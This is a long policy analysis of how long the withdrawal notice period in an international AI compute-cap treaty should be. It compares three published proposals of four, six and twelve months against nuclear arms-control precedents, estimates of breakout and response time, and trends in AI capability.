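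Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the treaty's governing council could cap yearly chip production at a level that replaces old chips and allows modest growth, but does not let a state stockpile enough to resume frontier development sooner after withdrawing. Members could generally sell each other chips, but selling chipmaking equipment would require the council's unanimous approval. Scher and colleagues worry especially about a country that joins, builds up its own chip industry with the other members' help, and then leaves. Its factories could keep supplying new chips, whereas chips bought before the exit would lose their value in a few years.

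A treaty could also take chips away from a state as it leaves. Under Plan A, if the deal broke down, computing capacity built since it began would be destroyed, for example by kill switches that each side's rival controls, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If the switches worked, a departing state would have only its older chips, and the hundredfold growth that worries Forethought would not help it. But the state would have a strong reason to disable the switches before they could be used.

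### How much training separates today's models from a dangerous one

The size of the training run that would produce a dangerous model affects the estimates more than anything else. It is also much harder to estimate than the number of chips, factories and data centres, which inspectors can count. On the same chips, a run ten times larger takes ten times as long. 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in little more than a day, but a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would take them more than three years, and the state would probably build more data centres first.

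Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. They chose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP because models of that size seemed safe with the methods of 2025, and because it left some room for methods to improve. The limit is therefore a cautious guess at what is safe, and it gives little idea of how much more training would be dangerous. Some unreleased model may already be so close that a few more days of training would make it dangerous. It is also possible that larger runs with present methods would never produce a dangerous model, in which case a departing state would first have to discover better methods, and nobody can predict when that would happen.

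Even people who want to build a treaty around breakout time consider their estimates uncertain. *AI breakout time* acknowledges that a pause designed for three years of breakout time might provide only one, and a pause designed for one year might provide four months. A notice period based on such an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Negotiators have more control over how many chips a state may keep. Halving that number doubles the time the state would need to complete a dangerous training run, however large such a run turns out to be.

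## Working out a length: time to resume against time to respond

The right length for a notice period depends on how fast a departing state could resume frontier development and how fast the other parties could respond. Nuclear officials have faced a similar problem at least twice, when they planned the IAEA's inspections and when they negotiated the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Neither case involved notice of withdrawal, but in both, officials had to compare how quickly a state could move towards a bomb with how quickly other governments could respond.

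### How nuclear officials chose their periods

The IAEA starts with how long a state would need to turn a given nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. It uses that time to set a target for how soon its inspectors should detect that a state has diverted enough of the material for one weapon.

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Detection target |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
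| The same materials in chemical compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, thorium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA's conversion times are cautious because the agency assumes that the state has already built the necessary plants, tested its methods and made all the non-nuclear parts. The detection targets come from the IAEA's 2001 glossary of inspection terms. Cochran (2005) recounts in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that an advisory group of technical experts had proposed detection goals as provisional guidelines in 1977.

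Cochran argues that the one-month target is too long because a state could finish a bomb's uranium parts well within a month, and far too short for diplomatic pressure to work. The United States took nine days at most to make the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb, while IAEA staff could not even get a report through the agency's board to the Security Council in a month. An AI treaty would have the same problem if its drafters based the notice period on training times alone. A large cluster may need 12 days for a 10²⁶ FLOP run, but drafters can't tell from that figure how long governments need to agree on a response.

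The IAEA's original inspection rules assumed that any state might have the plants to make bomb parts. In the early 2000s the agency began planning inspections for each state individually, taking account of what it can do. An ordinary exit clause is cruder because it requires the same notice from a state with a million advanced chips as from a state with none.

For Iran, negotiators chose the period first and then limited the equipment to match. They wanted Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for one bomb, to be at least a year. Chin and Lincy (2015), in *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?*, trace the figure to a January 2014 interview with Gary Samore, who had recently left a senior White House post. Samore thought a year's warning would leave more than enough time to destroy the facility, and the White House would settle for it. By October, Secretary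 of State John Kerry was calling a year the minimum, though he spoke only of having time to respond and did not mention force. Chin and Lincy could find no clear rationale for the number.

Before an interim deal in 2013, Iran's breakout time was two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). Iran was running more than 10,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and its stock included uranium that had already gone through about 90 percent of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. The 2015 deal allowed it 5,060 centrifuges and 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to a much lower level. According to JTA (2015), US energy secretary Ernest Moniz wrote that the deal would keep breakout time at a year or more for at least ten years.

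Many critics thought a year was too short. Derasat's *The Iran Time Bomb*, a reprinted Washington Post article, describes what would follow a suspected violation. American intelligence agencies might need months to convince themselves, the IAEA might spend months more arguing with Iran about access, and the Security Council would need at least a few months to agree on sanctions, which would begin to hurt only after that. The National Interest's *12 Months Is Not Enough Time to Stop an Iranian Nuclear Breakout* expected governments to quarrel over whether the evidence proved a violation, and then whether it was serious enough to act on. Chin and Lincy concluded that only the threat of military force could make a year sufficient.

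François Nicoullaud, a former French ambassador to Iran, made the opposite objection in The National Interest's *Iran Talks*, asking why governments that could not respond properly in two months would manage it in six. The Security Council's record on North Korea supports him, since the Council had three months in 2003 and hardly used them. Both objections can be right, because some responses take a year and governments that cannot agree will still waste extra time.

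The one-year margin did not last. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began to exceed its limits in May 2019, and by June 2020 its estimated breakout time had fallen to three to six months. Even if everyone had complied, the limits would have expired in stages after ten years, and breakout time would eventually have shrunk to weeks, according to Brookings, a Washington research institute. An AI treaty that relied on a long resumption time would have to keep tightening its limits as chips and training methods improved.

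Breakout time also did not include the time needed to build the weapon, which former American officials thought would take Iran about another year. The remaining parties to an AI treaty could not count on similar extra time, because a developer can start using a finished model within days.

### How long the remaining parties would need

Response time runs from the day a state gives notice to the day the other parties' measures protect them. An open withdrawal is easier to deal with than secret cheating, because nobody has to prove that the state is leaving. The other parties still have to find out what the withdrawing state could do, agree on a response and carry it out.

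The table gives rough estimates in months. They are judgments, informed by the cases above and by what states did after earlier withdrawals.

| Stage | Quick | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the state's chips, data centres and stored models | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Deliberate and decide | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Put sanctions and defences into effect, or restart a programme | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Total response time | 4 | 12 | 24 |

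All three estimates for verification assume that inspectors were already at work when the state gave notice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that the methods need substantial time for testing and implementation. If the parties began that work only after receiving notice, verification alone could take up the whole notice period.

Deliberation is the hardest stage to predict. The members of the Open Skies Treaty met 45 days after the American notice, and the Security Council took two months to pass its 1993 resolution on North Korea, but neither step changed the outcome. A single government can move faster. In 2003 the United States had bombers in Guam within eight weeks of North Korea's announcement. The slow estimate of nine months allows for an election in an important member state or a long dispute over how to respond.

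A ban on chip sales could start within days of a decision, since few companies make advanced chips, but it would do little about the chips a state already had. Financial sanctions work more slowly. The physicist Robert Goldston, whom Chin and Lincy quote, thought it "illusory" that new sanctions could change Iran's mind within a year. Defences could take as long to prepare, because thousands of hospitals, banks and power companies would have to fix weaknesses in their software before a stronger model could exploit them.

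Some governments would rather restart their own AI programmes, but they would first have to give notice themselves. If they give notice four months after the first state does, they will be free to restart four months after it, however long the notice period is. A longer notice period therefore does not help a party whose only response is to race, though it does allow more time for measures that are lawful while the treaty is in force, such as export bans and better defences.

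Secret cheating would require an even faster response. In Gan's model, a lagging rival catches up within twelve months, so a leader that took that long to respond would be too late from the first day. When the time available for a response drops below about seven months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the two countries gain from the pause. Growth in computing capacity brings the model to that point after 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last about 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the pause would not be worth starting. Gan assumed the payoffs, so the dates are only illustrative. But parties that had prepared to respond to a secret violation within a few months could use the same preparations if a state withdrew openly.

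### Two conditions

The notice period has to protect the remaining parties from a state that leaves to gain an advantage. It also has to let a state out in time if an outsider is about to overtake it. As a simple illustration, these aims give two conditions:

notice period + resumption time ≥ response time

notice period ≤ affordable wait

Resumption time here means the time a state still needs to resume after it exits, given any preparation the treaty allows during the notice period. The maximum wait is the longest a bound state can spend on notice without an outsider overtaking it. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose a treaty bound the United States but not China. If the United States took two months to recognise the danger and give notice, and needed one month to resume after its exit, it could wait four months without being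 overtaken. With a lead of only three months, any notice period would let China overtake it.

Both conditions can hold only if the resumption time plus the longest tolerable wait is at least as long as the response time. This test does not depend on the notice period, so if it fails, drafters cannot fix the clause by choosing a different length.

The table applies the conditions to three cases, in months, using the middle estimate of response time.

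| Case | Response time | Resumption time | Affordable wait | Notice periods that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in place, capable outsider | 12 | 1 | 4 | None |
| Chips removed before exit, capable outsider | 12 | 12 or more | 4 | Up to 4, if removal can be finished in time |
| Chips in place, no capable outsider | 12 | 1 | No limit | 11 or more |

If the chips stay in place and there is a capable outsider, the remaining parties need at least eleven months' notice, but a state threatened by the outsider can safely wait only four. A compromise of seven months would be too short for the remaining parties, who would have eight months to complete a twelve-month response, and three months too long for the threatened state.

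If a departing state has to give up its chips before it leaves, the twelve months it needs to replace them already give other states enough time to respond. The notice period then only has to last long enough to remove the chips and check that they are gone. Nobody has tried this on a large scale. A site with 1.1 million H100s, at the usual eight per server, would have 137,500 servers, and clearing it in three months would mean removing about 1,500 a day. That is a big job, but probably feasible for a state that cooperates.

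However, chip removal would also take chips from a state that leaves because an outsider is overtaking it. That state would be free of the treaty after four months but unable to train anything large for another year, so leaving would no longer protect it. The four-month limit in the second row makes sense only if the parties have another way to respond to an outsider, such as cutting off the outsider's chip supply or agreeing to raise the compute cap for every member at once.

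If there is no capable outsider, twelve months' notice meets both conditions with a month to spare. Two years would also meet them, but a party might need to leave sooner because another member was cheating.

### Which number matters most

Cutting a month from the response time reduces the shortfall as much as adding a month to the resumption time or the acceptable wait, but the parties can realistically change some of these numbers more than others. The next table starts from the case with chips in place and a capable outsider, where the parties are seven months short, and changes one number at a time.

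| Change | Shortest notice that protects the others | Longest notice a threatened state can afford | What fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 months | 4 months | Nothing |
| Response time rises to 24 months | 23 months | 4 months | Nothing |
| Response time falls to 6 months | 5 months | 4 months | Nothing |
| Response time falls to 4 months | 3 months | 4 months | 3 to 4 months |
| Resumption time rises to 4 months | 8 months | 4 months | Nothing |
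| Resumption time rises to 8 months | 4 months | 4 months | Exactly 4 months |
| Affordable wait falls to 2 months | 11 months | 2 months | Nothing |
| Affordable wait rises to 9 months | 11 months | 9 months | Nothing |
| Affordable wait rises to 21 months | 11 months | 21 months | 11 to 21 months |

The acceptable wait can change the most, because it depends on which countries join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next country would probably need a couple of years. Subtracting the same three months for giving notice and restarting from a two-year lead leaves an acceptable wait of 21 months, well over the twelve months in an ordinary notice clause. Persuading both countries to join would therefore help the treaty far more than any change to the notice period.

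A state would need roughly eight months at least to resume if its chips were gone but factories could still supply new ones. With a resumption time of eight months, only one notice length works, so a small error would leave none. If a resumption time estimated at twelve months turned out to be four, the remaining parties would need eight months' notice, but a threatened state could still wait only four. *AI breakout time* allows for an error of that size.

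The parties could shorten their response time by drafting export bans in advance and giving a small council the power to impose them. This would be easier than removing chips, but a government can block a prepared response as easily as an improvised one, so a response time of four months is probably too optimistic to rely on.

Smaller improvements to all three numbers could also work. With a response time of eight months, a resumption time of three and a tolerable wait of six, a notice period of five or six months would fit. Negotiators may find these smaller improvements easier to get than a very large concession on any one number.

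### What waiting costs against a free outsider

During the notice period, a state still bound by the treaty makes no progress on AI while a state outside it keeps working. The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks, then tested which ones AI models could complete. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

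*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months and that the longest horizons of public models are up to 27 hours. At that pace, a horizon grows by a factor of 2^(months ÷ 3.6). The last column of the table assumes the outsider starts seven months behind a bound state that makes no progress.

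| Length of wait | Growth in time horizon | A 27-hour horizon becomes | Outsider's horizon compared with the bound state's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 48 hours | About half |
| 6 months | 3 times | 86 hours | About four-fifths |
| 12 months | 10 times | 270 hours | 2.6 times as long |
| 24 months | 100 times | 2,700 hours | 26 times as long |

Six months' notice would leave the bound state slightly ahead when its exit took effect, though the outsider would pass it a month later. After twelve months, the outsider would have a clear lead. After twenty-four, the outsider's horizon would be about 700 hours, or roughly four months of full-time work, compared with 27 hours for the bound state if its horizon had not changed. The disadvantage from waiting grows much faster than the length of the wait, so a drafter should be more reluctant to go from twelve months to twenty-four than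 from three to six.

A time horizon ten times as long does not mean a model is ten times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The doubling time seems fairly solid. It moved by less than 10 percent when ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A change of 10 percent either way would put a year's growth in the horizon between about 8 and 13 times.

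It is less clear how well the measure describes ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares it with internal OpenAI and Google figures on the tasks their staff give to AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizons implied by METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Models are also weaker where success is hard to check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful. Epoch AI likewise found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. But those skills matter a great deal for building the next model, so the trend is more relevant to an AI treaty than to most other work.

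A treaty would also change the trend. The doubling time of 3.6 months comes from an industry whose leading developers are free to buy more chips and learn from one another's advances. If a treaty stopped most of them, an outsider would have less to copy. Gan assumes that a follower six months behind initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's discoveries and runs out of discoveries to copy as it closes the gap, which is why the follower needs twelve months to catch up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, adds that better algorithms might arrive much more slowly if training runs could not grow, since some methods may work only at a larger scale. An outsider with few chips would face that limit. If its doubling time rose to 7.2 months, its horizon would grow about threefold in a year instead of tenfold.

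An outsider with plenty of chips and good models could instead progress faster than the trend, because AI now speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this effect at one leading company, and Newsroom America reports that AI may be doubling Anthropic's pace of progress. The finding is hard to check independently, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

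Even the slower outsider in Gan's model leaves little time for a long notice period. Suppose the outsider begins racing on the day the treaty takes effect and catches the bound state twelve months later. If the bound state needs a month to restart and the notice period is four months, it must give notice by the end of the seventh month. With a twelve-month notice period, it would have had to give notice a month before the treaty took effect.

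An outsider might also stockpile chips for some years before it starts to race. In Gan's model, a follower that starts two years into the pause catches up in 5.7 months instead of twelve. If the bound state needs three months to give notice and restart, the longest it can wait without being caught falls from nine months to less than three. A four-month notice period that was short enough when the parties signed the treaty would then be too long.

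## Three published proposals: four, six and twelve months

Research on AI agreements has concentrated on what to restrict, and Finke notes that how an agreement should loosen or end has received little attention. At least three published proposals set a notice period, ranging from four to twelve months. The earliest is Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023). Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, published theirs in 2025. Finke's followed in 2026. All three would cap the computation used to train a model and let a state leave if it decides that extraordinary events require it.

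| Proposal | Notice period | What the state must give up before leaving | Reason for the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 6 months | Nothing | None given |
| Scher and colleagues | 12 months | Its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment | Time to dismantle them |
| Finke | 4 months | Nothing | The fastest a large data centre has been built |

### Six months, without a stated reason

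Miotti and Wasil would ban models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit that Scher and colleagues later chose. Their withdrawal clause uses the supreme-interests formula, under which a departing state would send the UN Secretary-General a notice describing the extraordinary events. Withdrawal would take effect six months after receipt. The wording is close to the NPT's, except that the state need not notify the Security Council.

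Miotti and Wasil do not explain why they chose six months. They name the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention among their models, but the NPT requires three months' notice and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days. They may have taken the figure from the ABM Treaty or the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, or thought that three months was too short.

The draft bans training, owning and using models above the limit, so a departing state should have no powerful model to start from, though it could easily hide a copy. It would still have all its chips. With 100,000 H100s, it could train a model above the limit three hours after its exit took effect.

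By the middle estimates in the previous section, the remaining parties need twelve months to respond. Six months' notice would give them only seven, including the month the departing state would need to resume. Six months would also be too long if a capable outsider were seven months behind, because a state could then safely wait only four months. Six months' notice would suit a treaty whose members could respond within seven months and whose capable outsiders were at least nine months behind.

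The treaty that Miotti and Wasil propose might do worse than these estimates suggest. It would enter into force 60 days after the second state ratified it, so at first it could bind only two countries and leave every other AI power unbound. Its members would also have promised only to negotiate about independent inspectors and an enforcement agency. If a state left before those negotiations finished, the others would lack the inspectors that the twelve-month estimate assumes, and would have to rely largely on their own intelligence and on what that state had reported about its chips.

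Each member would have to prepare and test plans for stopping dangerous AI development quickly. But the examples given are halting a training run and withdrawing access to a model, which a government can impose on a company in its own territory but not on a foreign state that has lawfully left. The members would also meet at least once a year, so there is roughly an even chance that a scheduled conference falls within any six-month notice period. Requiring a special conference after every notice of withdrawal, as the Open Skies Treaty does, would be an easy improvement.

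### Twelve months and a duty to dismantle

The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date. A state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the inspections. The withdrawal clause uses the supreme-interests formula but, unlike the NPT, does not require the state to describe the events that led it to withdraw.

During the twelve months, the state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either move its advanced chipmaking equipment and every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s abroad, under control that the treaty's governing council approves, or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond any they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses.

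The draft makes exit this hard for two reasons. If one country left to race for superintelligence, others might follow. The remaining parties might also attack a departing state that kept its chips. The draft allows them to respond to any attempt to build superintelligence, even by a state that has left, with sanctions, sabotage of computer systems and, as a last resort, military force. A departing state that dismantled its chips under inspection would give the others less reason to strike.

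The threat of force is therefore a departing state's main reason to dismantle, and it is least credible against the states that matter most. The draft's parties agree not to treat a measured strike under its terms as an act of aggression, but a state that has left has no such duty. If that state were the United States or China, an attack on its data centres could start a war between nuclear powers. As a precedent for acting against a former member, Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, but they concede that the sanctions did not stop its weapons programme.

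The twelve-month proposal is meant to allow ample time for dismantling, and cites the Outer Space Treaty's one-year notice period as a precedent. It does not estimate how long dismantling would take, but another part of the draft offers a rough guide. Members have 120 days after the agreement enters into force to locate their chip clusters, list them and gather them into declared sites. Dismantling would be simpler in that inspectors would already know where the chips were. But a departing state would have to empty or disable its large data centres, which could stay where they were during the initial 120 days. Twelve months is probably more than enough for the chips, though moving or disabling chipmaking equipment might take longer.

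The clause sets no deadlines within the year. A state could keep all its chips for eleven months and then refuse to hand them over. The clause does not expressly make dismantling a condition of leaving, so it is unclear whether such a state would have left when the year ended. Lawyers had a similar argument about North Korea and the NPT's three-month notice period. A provision that no exit takes effect until inspectors certify the dismantling would settle the legal question, but it would not get the chips out of the country. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures for parties that want them, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut off each other's chips, or data centres in third countries that could seize them.

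The governing council is a more serious weakness. At first it would consist of the United States and China, and it would decide by consensus. The withdrawal clause does not remove a departing state from the council during its notice period. If the United States gave notice, it could still veto an inspection of a suspected hidden data centre on its own territory and reject every proposed destination for its chips. Inspectors would still be at its declared sites, and China could use its own intelligence services, but hidden chips are the main worry when a state is about to leave.

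This problem seems to be an accident of redrafting. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same withdrawal clause. But its council had fifteen members and could approve such inspections by majority vote, so a departing state would have had only one of the fifteen votes. MIRI's researchers later reduced the council to the two leading powers and left the withdrawal clause almost unchanged.

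If a state did dismantle its chips, the remaining parties would be well protected. They would have twelve months' notice and at least another twelve while the state obtained new chips. That total of at least 24 months is twice what they need by the middle estimate. The state might need a decade, because it would also have lost its chipmaking equipment. Even a state that kept its chips but waited out the year would give the others thirteen months.

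A state that wanted to leave because of an outsider would fare much worse. Suppose it had a two-year lead, took two months to recognise the danger and give notice, waited twelve months and then needed twelve more to replace its chips. It could start training again after 26 months, two months after the outsider had caught up. With a seven-month lead, it would have no chance of restarting before the outsider caught up. These figures assume that somebody would sell it chips, but under the draft, members would normally refuse to sell chips to any state outside the agreement.

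Leaving would also be expensive. The state would have to give up all its large clusters, and at 2025 prices the chips in a single site the size of Colossus 2 would cost around $34 billion. Its hospitals and banks would lose any AI services that ran on those chips. In the United States, the government would probably have to compensate the owners, because the constitution requires payment when the government takes private property for public purposes, as Scher and colleagues note.

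The draft's limits on chip production and on sales of chipmaking equipment would also slow a departing state. These limits may be more dependable than the duty to dismantle, because they apply while a state still wants the benefits of membership.

The draft's writers claim little authority for its details. In annotations to the earlier version, they say that they were not well versed in international law and that many of the numbers were guesses. After the full draft appeared, one of its authors told a critic online that the team had no particular expertise in withdrawal terms, and expressed little confidence in the ones it had chosen. MIRI has not changed them since. The 2026 conference version by Scher and colleagues refers readers to the original appendices for the treaty text, and MIRI's *Summary*, also from 2026, still gives twelve months and a duty to cooperate in dismantling. The twelve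 months is best read as a placeholder, but the duty to dismantle is supported by an argument and deserves more attention.

### Four months to stay ahead of an outsider

Finke starts from the opposite problem, that members need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of a country outside the treaty. The proposal assumes that the NATO countries and China have joined a treaty with a compute cap, while some countries with much weaker AI industries have stayed out. One of these outsiders then acquires enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them.

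The notice period therefore depends on how fast the outsider can build. Finke reports that the fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build and that the fastest planned gigawatt site would take twelve. The proposal uses the four-month figure, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free of the treaty at about the time the outsider's data centre opened.

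The calculation assumes that the treaty's limit is roughly what a single American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run, and that construction times will not shrink. If the limit were much lower, an outsider could reach it with a smaller site that takes less time to build. Finke also assumes that members can neither prevent an outsider from gaining computing capacity nor predict when it will, but acknowledges that large-scale monitoring of chips might make this assumption wrong. Members who saw the outsider ordering chips could give notice before construction started, and could then accept a longer wait.

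Even if all these assumptions hold, four months leaves no time for delay. Suppose a member takes two months to detect the construction and give notice, and needs another month to restart its own programme after leaving. If the two countries' training runs take equally long and the outsider needs four months to build its data centre, the member can keep up only if the notice period is one month or less. If the outsider needs twelve months to build, the notice period can be as long as nine. Finke's scenario therefore supports anything from one to nine months, depending on the type of data centre and how quickly governments react.

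The previous section also calculated an allowable wait of four months, for a capable outsider seven months behind, but the match with Finke's figure is a coincidence. That calculation assumed China was outside the treaty, whereas Finke assumes it is inside. If both the United States and China were members, a two-year lead over the next country would allow a wait of about 21 months. Finke's much shorter period makes sense only if an outsider can close most of that gap by buying chips.

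Finke adds that four months falls at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed. That is fairly short but not unusual. But few of those agreements resemble a limit on AI training, so the ranking is not evidence that four months would be enough. Finke's survey of older treaties gives the NPT's notice period as six months when it is three, but the four-month recommendation does not depend on that figure.

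The proposal's weak point is that Finke does not consider how long the remaining parties would need. A departing state would keep its chips and could resume within about a month, which gives the others five months for a response that takes twelve. A state that only wanted a lead could also cite the same foreign data centre and leave on the same terms. Finke does not say how the other members should respond to a withdrawal they consider illegitimate.

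Finke accepts this risk because the members would have little power over one another anyway. The proposal assumes they cannot shut off each other's chips and that a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation. Such a state would be more likely to violate the treaty if it were restricted too tightly. Finke therefore gives national sovereignty more weight than precedent or ease of verification. But Finke rates withdrawal for extraordinary events as a poor indicator of whether it is safe to resume AI development, because a state may leave out of fear while the danger from AI is as great as ever.

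Finke proposes four months' notice for a case that Finke considers pessimistic. Finke thinks it more likely that every country able to host frontier development would join, and would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. The proposed treaty would initially last five years, so members would not permanently give up their right to leave. States could therefore accept the lack of an exit more easily than they could in the permanent treaty that Scher and colleagues propose.

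Finke supports having no exit clause by citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the controversial exits from the ABM Treaty and the NPT. The naval treaty is an odd example, because it had a withdrawal clause and Japan used it. Its success is better evidence for a long lock-in and two years' notice than for having no exit.

Leaving out the clause could also produce the kind of dispute that Finke wants to avoid. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, a state may sometimes withdraw because of a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke suggests that this would likely apply if an outsider had a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But Article 62 covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and the negotiators of an AI treaty would certainly have foreseen this one. A member that feared being overtaken would therefore have a strong reason to leave even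 though its legal case was weak.

### Exit as a danger and exit as a safeguard

Peacock and colleagues treat a right to leave as a state's insurance against change, and a long notice period as its protection against members who would leave suddenly to gain an advantage. Finke's clause is almost entirely insurance, written for a cautious state that an outsider has forced to leave. Scher and colleagues imagine a state that leaves to race, and their clause is almost entirely protection. Negotiators cannot know which kind of state will use the clause, and a government could easily have both motives.

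A state that feared an outsider would almost certainly refuse to dismantle its chips in order to leave. If it did dismantle them, it would lose the means to compete while the outsider kept its own, and it would still face attack if it tried to rebuild. It would do better to remain a member and press for action against the outsider. If that failed, it could train AI in secret or openly break the agreement. The right to leave under this draft would be nearly worthless in the emergency for which negotiators invented the supreme-interests formula. Governments would see this before they signed, and some might refuse to join.

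Scher and colleagues would answer that members should stop the outsider instead of racing it. They believe superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone, whichever country built it. On that view, a state that leaves to stay ahead gains no safety and creates a second danger. This argument will not persuade a government that expects the first country to build superintelligence to dominate the others, or one that doubts superintelligence is close. The exit terms therefore suit a treaty whose members share Scher and colleagues' view of the risk. The author who had little confidence in the terms similarly argued that leaders worried enough to sign would not find withdrawal attractive.

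In a post on states outside the agreement, MIRI argues that the United States, China and their close allies could deny outsiders nearly all advanced chips and the machines that make them. MIRI considers departing members an "outsized risk" by comparison, because members would hold most of the world's AI hardware. This argument is strong if both the United States and China have joined, but much weaker if China is the outsider, since China makes some of its own chips.

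MIRI concedes that denying outsiders chips might not be enough. Members that have their own hardware and are not certain they can stop an outsider's project may abandon the agreement and join the race. Scher and colleagues also accept that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A duty to dismantle would not restrain a government at that point, and would more likely discourage it from giving any notice.

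Finke could similarly answer the charge that four months is too short by arguing that a great power held to the treaty only by its reputation may ignore a twelve-month notice period in an emergency. But a year's wait and the loss of its chips might deter a government that faced no emergency and merely hoped for an advantage. That government would find four months with its chips intact tolerable.

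Finke's clause could also let a fairly weak outsider bring down the treaty. Suppose such a country starts building a large data centre and the United States gives notice. China would have good reason to follow within days. Little more than four months later, the two leading AI powers could be racing again, and each would be a greater threat to the other than the outsider was. A twelve-month period would give them more time to stop the outsider together and revoke their notices.

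The members could also respond to an outsider without anyone leaving. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Coalition Technical Body can change the limit on training for all members, subject to a veto by the council. A modest increase might let them keep their lead while inspections continued. But the United States and China would each hold a veto, and they might disagree about how dangerous the outsider was. If the less worried country blocked the increase, the other would have to accept the old limit, give up its chips to leave, or break the agreement.

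## Ways around the notice period and clauses that close them

A government that wants to be free of a treaty sooner than its exit clause allows can announce a suspension, argue that general treaty law releases it, or cheat in secret. It can also count the notice period wrongly, as North Korea did when it claimed that one day's notice was enough. Any of these can reduce a twelve-month notice period to nothing, and careful drafting only partly prevents them.

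### Suspension without notice

New START required three months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia gave none. On 21 February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, and stressed that it was not withdrawing. According to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), the Russian foreign ministry gave two legal grounds. It accused the United States of a material breach, partly because American sanctions had hampered Russian inspectors, and claimed a fundamental change of circumstances, saying that the United States now sought Russia's "strategic defeat". The US State Department called the suspension legally invalid and said that Russia was still bound by the treaty.

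In March the United States stopped sending Russia its twice-yearly data on nuclear forces, and in June it stopped its daily notifications. It called these steps countermeasures, which international law allows in response to another state's breach if they are proportionate and reversible. Russia did not resume participation before the treaty expired in February 2026, so its suspension lasted almost three years, about twelve times the notice period it had skipped.

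Russia promised to keep observing the limits on missiles and warheads, so the main loss was verification. The two countries had paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022, and in November it called off a meeting of the treaty's commission four days before it was due to start. The United States had six months of informal warning, twice what the exit clause would have given it. A party to an AI treaty could likewise promise to respect the compute cap but shut out the inspectors, leaving the other parties unsure whether it was complying. The United States could still count Russian missile silos by satellite, but satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers.

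Ukraine's suspension of the mine convention began, by Ukraine's own count, before anyone else had received notice of it. The United Nations' *Depositary Notification C.N.385.2025.TREATIES-XXVI.5* (2025) gives 17 July 2025 as the start of the suspension. The UN dates Ukraine's communication to 18 July and sent it to the other parties on 21 July.

President Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention on 29 June, according to the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025). But a lawful withdrawal would have been useless to Ukraine, because under the convention it could not take effect until the war ended. Parliament instead voted to suspend the convention until Russia's armed aggression stops completely (299 deputies voted in favour, according to Babel's *Ukraine will suspend participation in the convention*). Russia never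 joined the convention and has laid mines in Ukraine on a huge scale. Ukraine's foreign ministry called the step a matter of national survival, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025).

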